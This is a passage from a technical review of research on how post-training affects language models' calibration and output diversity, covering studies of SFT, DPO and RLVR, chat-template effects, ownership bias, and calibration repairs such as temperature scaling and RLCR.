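Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss, counting only whether the top answer is correct, is −(0.6 log 0.7 + 0.4 log 0.3), or 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, the lowest that any probability would give. Miscalibration therefore raises a base model's training loss, so gradient descent tends to reduce it.

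A reward for correct answers, by contrast, favours giving the likelier answer every time. Suppose these questions have two plausible answers, with the model's favourite right 60% of the time and the other right 40% of the time. A model that gives the favourite with probability $p$ earns an average reward of 0.6$p$ + 0.4(1 − $p$), which is 0.54 at a probability of 70% and 0.60 at 100%. The KL penalty limits the shift towards 100% by pulling the model towards the starting model's probabilities, but the reward still moves it away from them. Neither the reward nor the penalty measures whether confidence matches accuracy.

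Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument from single tokens to whole answers. They group answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They prove that a model's confidence in its favoured answer is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence would lower the model's loss. One such adjustment would make every wording of the favoured answer less likely wherever the model is 70% confident.

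The proof covers only this equivalence, and the rest of the argument is a conjecture with partial support. The conjecture assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. Since a language model writes one token at a time, making "Paris" less likely means changing the probabilities from the first token. This adjustment should be easy only if the network can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right.

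The conjecture predicts that base models will be calibrated on questions they answer directly. It does not predict this for models trained by RLHF, DPO or RLVR, or for any model that reasons in writing, because the final answer to a hard problem is usually unpredictable until the model has worked through the problem.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 tests on base and instruct models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics sets and two trivia sets, and every prompt included five worked examples. They sampled 50 answers to each question, then measured confidence as the share of samples that gave the most common answer and accuracy as whether that answer was right. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. Many instruct models were miscalibrated,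 typically because they were overconfident.

With a chain of thought, base models became underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of samples gave it. Part of this gap comes from measuring confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer, and accuracy as how often that answer is right. If 60% of the samples for every question agree on the right answer, confidence is 60% but accuracy is 100%. Grading each sample separately would put accuracy at 60% too, and the model would look calibrated. Instruct models with a chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder competition problems.

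The most direct test of the mechanism used small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models, each trained to predict the spread of the model's answers to a GSM8K question from the question alone. The model was well calibrated when the adapter predicted this spread accurately and poorly calibrated when it didn't, as with chains of thought. This is a correlation across a few model sizes and answer styles, but the theory predicts it.

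### Which training stage does the damage

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, so on this theory it should harm calibration less than preference training does. Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B, a version of it after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

An older experiment found nearly the opposite. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that instruction tuning worsened LLaMA-7B's calibration, while RLHF afterwards added no significant harm. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found harm at every stage. It tested the released checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B on TriviaQA, using the average probability of the answer's tokens as confidence. ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. It was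 only 0.027 when the base model scored the final model's answers. This suggests that much of the damage came with SFT, although the base model did not write those answers.

Overfitting could reconcile these results. The theory predicts calibration only on data like the training data, and only while training keeps lowering the loss on new examples. Zhu and colleagues made three passes over a small dataset, and calibration usually worsened with each pass. A model trained on volunteer-written conversations was better calibrated than LLaMA on MMLU after the first pass, but its calibration then worsened. Training on synthetic data from the Alpaca project, which is more repetitive, harmed calibration more. With low-rank adaptation, calibration worsened only slightly. The RLHF runs also used low-rank adaptation, which may explain why RLHF looked harmless. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a similar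 explanation for overconfident image classifiers, whose developers often keep training after the loss on test images has begun to rise.

### The same questions with and without a chat template

The best-known early evidence of this damage is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which plotted accuracy against confidence for the base model and for the model after RLHF. The base model's confidence was close to its accuracy, but the two diverged after RLHF. Few developers have repeated this comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

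A before-and-after plot cannot separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the chat format usually introduced with it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates them by testing six matched pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU. It tests the base model with a plain prompt, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template. Confidence is measured as the probability the model assigns to the answer's letter.

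| Model | Accuracy (%): base / post-trained with template | ECE: base | ECE: post-trained, plain prompt | ECE: post-trained, template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 / 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 / 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 / 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 / 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 / 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
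| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 / 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1 / 72.9 | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

With the prompt unchanged, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and ECE by 0.131. Adding the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027. Training therefore caused most of the loss of calibration, which was greater for the smaller model in each family. The paper calls the treatment "instruction tuning", but the models are finished releases, so the experiment cannot show which stage of post-training was responsible.

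Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. With the template, it got 41.9% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.421, so it must have been almost fully confident in nearly every answer. The paper describes scoring the probabilities of all four options, but an ECE this high is arithmetically possible only if the calculation used the chosen option alone. The other options have near-zero probability and are mostly wrong, so including them would lower the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

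### Whose answer it is

A chat template also labels the answer as the assistant's own. To test the label's effect, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four answer options in either the assistant's turn, as though the model had just given it, or the user's turn, and asked the model how likely the option was to be right. Placing it in the assistant's turn raised confidence by 16 points when they measured the probability of "true", 18 points for stated percentages, and 27 points for ratings in words such as "somewhat high". ECE rose by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. On GSM8K, ECE also rose, by an average of 0.08 to 0.14 depending on the method. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, it rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

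Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence, which takes little effort and no retraining. The improvement seems to come mostly from lower confidence overall. A model's confidence in the four options for a question should add up to 100%, but the totals were 198% to 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% when it was in the user's. Three of the four options are wrong, so almost anything that makes the model less confident will reduce ECE. The study found little separation between confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the prompt's wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for some of the difference.

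A preference for familiar answers may also contribute. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked models to rate answers without saying where they came from. Models gave their own wrong answers confidence ratings 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answers to the same questions.

### How far the result depends on the confidence signal

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state a percentage for each option, the six base models that had an average ECE of 0.06 on MMLU averaged 0.39. The post-trained models, with their templates, averaged 0.61. These figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table, because here every option counts and most options are wrong. Still, in all 18 comparisons (six pairs and three ways of asking), the post-trained model with its template was worse calibrated than its base model. The template's own effect was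 less consistent. When the researchers used the probability of "true" as the measure of confidence, adding the template lowered ECE in three of the six post-trained models.

Kim and Kang tested five post-trained models on four question sets, for 20 settings in all. In each setting, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token confidence was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was almost identical, at 0.309 and 0.308, because underconfidence after the bare question became overconfidence after the original prompt.

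The choice of context also affected whether stated or token confidence looked better. Between these two contexts, the signal with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 settings, and the signal with the higher AUROC changed in 8, counting only changes that the statistical intervals support. Token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, while stated confidence stayed at 0.702. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so the context must have changed that ranking. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, and moving the label "Answer:" from the user's turn to the assistant's made little difference.

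This is a problem for studies that compare a base model after worked examples with a post-trained model in its chat template, because some of the gap may come from the context. The shift was weaker in base models, so context does not affect both sides of the comparison equally. The MMLU results are less likely to be affected, because Kim and Kang found that in a multiple-choice format the AUROC shift averaged only 0.043 and the signal with the higher AUROC never changed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the increase of 0.131 in their plain-prompt condition, which gives both models the same text.

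### Why mathematics looks so much worse than MMLU

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every "base" model tested had an ECE above 0.3 on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. On MMLU, the ECEs of the six base models ranged from 0.04 to 0.10.

The contrast is partly due to different meanings of "base". In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the base is the model they start training from, Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, which Alibaba had already post-trained. The task also differs, since the model works through a solution before answering, whereas on MMLU the tester reads a single letter.

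A model's measured calibration can vary with the difficulty of the test, even when its weights stay the same. With confidence read from token probabilities, Qwen3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.075 on MATH-500, where it answered 84.7% of the problems correctly. On the much harder AIME 2024, it answered 27.5% correctly and its ECE was 0.461. If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. An easy test can therefore miss overconfidence that would show up on a hard one. Mathematics as a subject does not explain the poor calibration, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on it when they answered immediately.

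### Whether RLVR makes calibration worse

Ma and colleagues argue that RLVR itself causes severe overconfidence. In their theory, rewarding only correctness drives the model to put all its probability on one solution. This overstates the case, since the model gets the same reward however it divides its probability among correct solutions. Either way, a model at the optimum is fully confident in its final answer to every training question, and that confidence may carry over to new questions that it gets wrong.

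The measured ECE often moves the other way.

| Study | Starting model | Training | Test and signal | ECE before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, already post-trained | RLVR | Five mathematics tests, token probability | 0.311 → 0.248 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, already post-trained | RLVR | Five mathematics tests, stated | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, already post-trained | RLVR | Eight mathematics tests, stated | 0.344 → 0.315 |
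| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, already post-trained | RLVR | Eight general tests, stated | 0.469 → 0.515 |
| Tan and colleagues | Olmo 2 7B after DPO | RLVR | TriviaQA, token probability | 0.196 → 0.212 |

The rows for Wang and colleagues come from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. None of the five rows starts from a true base model. They show the effect of further reinforcement learning on a model that is probably already overconfident, so a fall in ECE here does not mean that the model has regained its base model's calibration.

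ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises. If a model's confidence is 95% on every answer, its ECE is 0.45 when half its answers are right and 0.35 when 60% are. Something similar seems to have happened in Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests, where accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.2%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 94% before training and 96% after. On the general tests, training on mathematics raised average confidence from 92% to 95%, by the same estimate, even though accuracy slipped from 45.4% to 43.9%.

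Ma and colleagues know that ECE can mislead in this way, so they also report positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 with token probabilities and fell from 0.426 to 0.363 with stated confidence. By the paper's definition, positive calibration error is part of ECE and cannot exceed it, but 0.362 is well above the corresponding ECE of 0.248. The calculation must differ from the definition, perhaps by averaging over only the answers in the overconfident bins. If so, the rise with token probabilities means that those answers became more overconfident, but it doesn't show whether overconfidence grew overall.

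The firmer evidence of harm in this study is that confidence became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. AUROC, which measures this, fell from 0.796 to 0.749 with token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532, barely better than chance, with stated confidence. Wang and colleagues found almost no such change, with AUROC rising from 0.719 to 0.732 on mathematics and falling from 0.657 to 0.642 elsewhere.

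*Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) compares a true base model with its instruct version and also reports an improvement. ECE on GSM8K was 0.65 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.28 for the instruct version. But this is only one pair of small models, and the paper does not make clear which confidence signal the figures use.

### Inflated confidence or a lost ranking

Temperature scaling is the standard repair for inflated confidence. It divides the scores behind the model's probabilities by a constant, which the tester fits on questions with known answers. If this works, the probabilities must already have contained information about which answers were doubtful. Tan and colleagues used TriviaQA to compare temperature scaling with a more elaborate repair, in which the base model scores the post-trained model's answers. Neither repair changes the answers.

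| Post-trained model | Own confidence: ECE / Brier | Temperature scaling: ECE / Brier | Scored by base model: ECE / Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 / 0.209 | 0.023 / 0.170 | 0.031 / 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 / 0.312 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.112 / 0.179 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212 / 0.247 | 0.029 / 0.194 | 0.027 / 0.195 |

The Brier scores are the most informative part of this table because, once ECE is small, differences between scores for the same answers mostly reflect how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. By that measure, using one constant does about as well as restoring the whole base model. On these trivia questions, post-training seems to have inflated confidence but mostly preserved how answers rank by confidence.

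The constant works less well outside the setting it was fitted in. When Tan and colleagues fitted it for Llama on one question set and applied it to another, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.089 higher on average than when they fitted and applied it on the same set, because the right amount of correction depends on the model's accuracy. Kim and Kang likewise found that a correction fitted in one prompt context failed in the other.

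Tan and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no graded answers. They trained a linear map from the post-trained model's final-layer activations to the base model's, then passed the result through the base model's output layer. Across five question sets and three models, the average ECE was 0.186, against 0.164 when the base model did the scoring. The map worked about as well on question sets outside its training data, so the post-trained activations must still carry much of the information behind the base model's confidence. However, even the base model's scoring was poorly calibrated on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with an ECE of 0.23 to 0.32.

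Stated confidence is harder to repair. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 50%. Most answers, right or wrong, had one of a few high values. Rescaling can change those values but cannot separate answers that share one. Information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones may still be elsewhere in the model, since Ma and colleagues' RLVR model had an AUROC of 0.749 from its token probabilities and only 0.532 from its stated confidence.

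Several training methods therefore reward the stated number directly. One of them, RLCR, gives the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The second term is a Brier penalty. If answers of a certain kind are right 60% of the time, the penalty is smallest on average when the model states 60%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, RLCR brought ECE on mathematics down to 0.145, from 0.315 with ordinary RLVR, and raised AUROC from 0.732 to 0.824. Accuracy was slightly higher as well. Ma and colleagues found that the method cost accuracy, which fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024. They attribute this to a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration in an overconfident model. Their alternative, DCPO, applies one reward to the reasoning and another to the confidence statement, and it reached an average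 ECE of 0.128 with about the same accuracy as RLVR.

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model sometimes produces, and these models rarely produce low ones. Wang and colleagues' method, CalibSFT, therefore adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The target confidence for an answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's grade (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, correct answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. Starting RLCR from this model lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on the general tests. AUROC rose in both cases. These gains are weaker evidence that the ability had survived than the linear map is, because training on thousands of graded answers may have taught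 it again. On the general tests, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning made the model's stated confidence more accurate on average, cutting ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but less useful for picking out its mistakes, with AUROC falling from 0.657 to 0.612.

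## How far the range of outputs narrows

Many requests have no single right answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o may pick 7 more than 60% of the time when a user asks for a random number between 1 and 10. The paper classes this as a form of miscalibration, because the model's answers lack the spread the task calls for. The right spread is obvious for a random number but not for a story or a summary, so researchers usually compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Post-trained models tend to give less varied outputs than their base models. Whether this counts as damage depends on the quality of the missing outputs.

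### Measuring variety

Lexical diversity is variety of wording, and semantic diversity is variety of meaning. A simple lexical measure is the share of words that are distinct. Semantic measures rely on an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The usual score is the average cosine distance between pairs of outputs for the same prompt:

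$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $K$ is the number of outputs and $e_i$ is the vector for output $i$. The score is 0 when every output has the same meaning.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. The tester puts the cosine similarities in a $K \times K$ matrix, divides it by $K$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and calculates

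$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The result is 1 if all the outputs are identical and $K$ if no two are at all similar.

Suppose two models each suggest a holiday four times. The first writes "Try Lisbon", "Go see Portugal's capital", "Lisbon would suit you" and "Consider visiting Lisbon". The second writes "You should visit" every time, but names a different city each time: Lisbon, Nairobi, Kyoto and Lima.

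| Model | Distinct words | Semantic diversity | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 11 of 13 (85%) | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 7 of 16 (44%) | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The last two columns assume that any two answers from the first model have a similarity of 1, and any two from the second have a similarity of 0.6. The first model's wording varies much more, but its answers all express the same idea.

Most of the studies below replace the plain word count with expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). EAD counts the distinct words and short phrases in a text, then divides by the number expected from random draws of the same length, because longer texts repeat more words and phrases. Some studies also measure logical diversity with a classifier that labels whether one output implies or contradicts another.

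### RLHF compared with instruction tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran an early controlled test. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens.

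The RLHF model's summaries of any one post were much less varied than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were also more alike, though the difference was smaller. Logical diversity barely changed. The reward model alone does not explain the similarity across posts, because using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries for each post did not reduce variety across posts in wording or meaning.

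Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should preserve diversity. Instead, diversity fell further and performance also fell, and they had no explanation for this.

The finding is more limited than people often assume. Initial experiments with instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the diversity measures are suited to short outputs. The comparison also starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't measure variety that SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* compared the stages and found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the spread of next-token predictions and on the variety of finished outputs.

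### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give the most detailed account of the stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 with seven billion parameters. One was the base model, three came from the Think route, and three came from the Instruct route, which produces an assistant that answers without written reasoning. Both routes go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The other six were RL-Zero models, which the developers made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

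The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They removed the reasoning traces before measuring, so the results cover only final answers. The table shows changes in semantic diversity as percentages of the base model's level, averaged over the tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
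| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, Think's 16 solutions amounted to 1.3 different ones, compared with 2.1 for the base model.

On story prompts, Think's lexical diversity rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This is the Lisbon pattern, with similar stories told in varied words. Part of the lexical rise may occur because the base model repeats phrases within a single story, which EAD also penalises.

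The Instruct figure for SFT includes the effect of earlier training on the Think data. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Training on the Instruct data then raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. The Think data consisted of reasoning traces from two teacher models, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources and had no reasoning traces. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data largely determine where the loss occurs. That is plausible, but the two SFT runs also started from different checkpoints, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the data.

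Some of the variety that Instruct regained was of little use. On news summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, its semantic diversity after SFT was 0.223, compared with 0.083 for Think at the same stage. But a language model judge preferred Instruct's summary to the reference only 20% of the time, compared with 97% for Think's. DPO then cut Instruct's diversity to 0.075 and raised its win rate to 95%. Measuring only diversity would have shown a serious loss at this stage, even though the summaries became much better.

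The high figure for RL-Zero is also less impressive because most of these models had changed little. They scored between 49.8% and 61.0% on GSM8K, against 56.0% for the base model and 93.0% for Think. Judges preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. One version did improve greatly at code, from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It didn't lose overall variety, but its correct programs were more alike than the base model's.

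All 13 models belong to one family and have the same size, so the stage-by-stage percentages may be specific to Olmo 3. The models were also all sampled at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At its recommended settings, the base model's average semantic diversity was 0.368 instead of 0.323, so using the same temperature for every model slightly understates the loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues ran this check only on the base model, so it is unknown how much diversity a higher temperature would restore to the others.

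### Taking the reasoning away

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this format might narrow the range of its answers. To test this, the researchers started the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning block, which makes them answer immediately. If the format were responsible, the answers should become more varied again.

Preventing the model from writing out its reasoning changed semantic diversity by less than 0.06 in either direction on 12 of the 15 tasks, while accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. The Instruct model, which never writes out its reasoning, gave an equally narrow range of outputs. On these tasks, training seems to have changed which answers the model gives, whether or not it reasons first.

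In summarisation, removing the reasoning restored most of the diversity Think had lost relative to the base model, although Karouzos and colleagues write that no task recovered its diversity. On Reddit posts, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, against 0.353 for the base model. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. But the win rate fell from 38% to 13% on the Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on the news articles, so much of the regained diversity probably came from bad summaries. The test also puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for, and because it changes only the reasoning block, it can't rule out an effect of the chat template.

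### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

A model that stops making mistakes will usually produce less varied outputs, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 outputs and once over only the correct ones. They treat the drop that remains among correct outputs as real narrowing.

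The reported genuine share of the narrowing was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit. It was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (short Python exercises) and under 10% on HumanEval. The averages in the paper's appendix imply higher shares for MBPP and IFEval. On MBPP, Think's diversity fell by 0.202 over all outputs (from 0.291 to 0.089) and by 0.132 over correct ones (from 0.196 to 0.064), which makes the genuine share 65%. The same calculation gives 62% for Instruct on MBPP, and 95% and 91% for the two models on IFEval. The discrepancy may come from averaging over prompts in a different way. The genuine share is highest on IFEval by either calculation, but the 38% for MBPP is uncertain.

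Even a correct calculation would compare answers to questions of different difficulty, because the base model's correct answers come disproportionately from easy questions, while Think's include harder ones. The problem is worst on HumanEval, where the base model's success rate is 1.6% in one of the paper's tables and 18% in another, so its correct programs are few and probably unrepresentative.

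Narrowing matters for majority voting, which samples several answers and keeps the most common. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0% to 80.4%. It raised Think's by only 0.4 points, but Think was already at 93% and had little room to improve. Algebra problems from MATH allow a fairer comparison, because Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both scored about 49% on them before voting. Voting added about 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct solutions were twice as varied as Think's.

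In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that preference training increases useful variety. They described an input, such as a list of tuples of four numbers, and asked models to write any function that processes it. They sampled 32 programs for each of 108 such tasks. A program was valid if it returned a value without an error on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on all of those inputs. They define effective semantic diversity as the share of the 32 programs that are both valid and distinct.

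Suppose a base model and a preference-tuned model each write 32 programs. The base model writes 8 valid programs, all different, and the tuned model writes 30 valid programs, of which 15 are different. If the score is the share of the 32 programs that are both valid and different from each other, the tuned model scores 47% and the base model 25%, even though half of the tuned model's valid programs are repeats.

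Shypula and colleagues found roughly the same pattern in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and the Tülu models made from them. Preference-tuned models scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than SFT models on effective diversity, but 1.31 lower when the comparison covered only valid programs. Preference training made the good outputs more repetitive, as in the Olmo study, but it produced so many more of them that effective diversity was still higher overall. The first comparison may be affected by a flaw in the paper's pairwise version of the measure, which, as printed, counts a working program and a broken one as different and so gives some credit for failure.

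For stories, the result depends on how much weight quality gets. A language model rated each story's quality and the similarity of each pair. Each pair's score was the two stories' quality multiplied by their dissimilarity. Preference-tuned models scored higher on this measure, although their stories were more alike when quality was not counted.

Answers can also look alike because each one contains more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, attribute most of the reported loss of diversity in open-ended question answering to two changes. Alignment suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful content, and it produces longer answers that combine information spread over several of the base model's responses. If half of a base model's samples say that Pluto is a planet and half say that it is not, an aligned model may explain both positions every time. Its answers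 would then be nearly identical, and an embedding measure would show a loss of diversity, even though every reader gets both views. The same shift appeared when the researchers aligned the model by prompting instead of fine-tuning.

A single answer can represent many viewpoints only if it covers their range, and current models do this poorly. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used judgments from a US-representative sample of 1,208 people to measure how much of the range of viewpoints eight models covered on 60 questions. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 means full coverage. The study did not sample base models, so it does not show whether alignment removed the missing views or the models never offered them.

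### Why larger models tell more similar stories

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, as might be expected from their greater knowledge, but that larger instruct models did not. They compared base models with the instruct models made from them, using the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre.

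The diversity score was the average entropy of these labels. Entropy is 0 if every story is set in a forest, and it rises as the settings become more numerous and more evenly spread. The score rose with model size among the base models and fell among the instruct models, so the gap between them widened. An earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench, reported the same reversal for ordinary prompts.

In the question-by-question counts by Harmon and colleagues, larger Qwen2.5 instruct models lost fewer correct answers overall. Keeping correct answers is evidently a separate matter from keeping variety. However, the story test does not filter for quality, so some of the base models' variety may come from stories that drift off topic or make no sense.

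Springer and colleagues attribute the reversal to how closely a model fits its post-training data. That data covers a narrower range of topics than the pretraining data, and a larger model can imitate it more closely, including its narrowness. In their training runs, models with a lower loss on post-training data wrote less varied stories, as did models trained on more examples.

Their remedy also supports the explanation. During pretraining, they put a short description of each document's topic and contents before the document, so the model learned to write a description and then a matching text. In post-training, the model learned from the responses but not the descriptions, so its choice of subject stayed mostly as pretraining had shaped it. This 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between an ordinary instruct model and the base model. The method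 can't be applied to a finished model because it requires changing the pretraining data.

### Prompts that restore some variety

Springer and colleagues also tried two ways of prompting a finished model for more variety. In the first, the model brainstorms ideas and then writes from them. In the second, it writes several different stories in the same conversation, so that it can avoid repeating itself. The second method recovered more variety, but neither closed the gap with the base models. With several stories per conversation, larger Llama instruct models were about as diverse as smaller ones, but larger Qwen models were still less diverse than smaller ones.

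Testers can also change the chat template. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruct models the same requests with the full template and as plain instructions. Out of 1,024 requests for a random news item, the templated prompt produced mostly science stories, while the plain one also produced sport, health and politics. Across nine tasks, the plain prompt gave more varied outputs in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Qwen2.5 7B, semantic diversity on a set of short stories was 0.176 with the template and 0.374 without it.

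The weights were the same in both conditions, so at least some of the variety that seems lost is only harder to elicit. This qualifies Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the loss cannot be repaired at inference time. As with calibration, part of a measured gap between base and instruct models may come from the template. Replacing the template's special tokens with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", still left the outputs less varied than a bare instruction did, so the special tokens are not essential to the effect.

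Simpler remedies had mixed results. Raising the temperature increased variety with both kinds of prompt, but much less with the template. Yun and colleagues also kept the template and told a three-billion-parameter Llama model to be creative. Its travel recommendations became more varied than with the plain prompt, but the diversity of its short stories rose only from 0.199 to 0.226, compared with 0.377 for the plain prompt. The entropy of its book recommendations fell from 2.15 to 0.95.

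Dropping the template can make the answers worse as well as more varied. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned another Llama model of that size on the Tülu 3 data with a template, then tested it without one. GSM8K accuracy fell from 39.4% to 23.9%, slightly below the base model's 26.2%, and the IFEval score fell by almost half. Some of the extra variety may therefore arise because the model has partly stopped behaving like an assistant. When Yun and colleagues both trained and tested a version without a template, using the same data, it scored 43.6% on GSM8K and gave more varied answers than the templated model on eight of the nine diversity tasks.

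## Whether trained models solve fewer problems in many attempts

The narrowing of a model's outputs matters most when a program can check the answers, because the model can then attempt a problem hundreds of times and needs to succeed only once. Several studies have found that a model trained with reinforcement learning solves more problems than its starting model when each gets one attempt, but fewer when each gets many. Some researchers conclude that the training makes the model more reliable at reaching solutions it could already find, but adds no new solutions and loses a few. The most careful tests found this reversal in some models but not others, and the loss, where it occurred, was about 2% of problems or less.

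### Pass@k and its estimator

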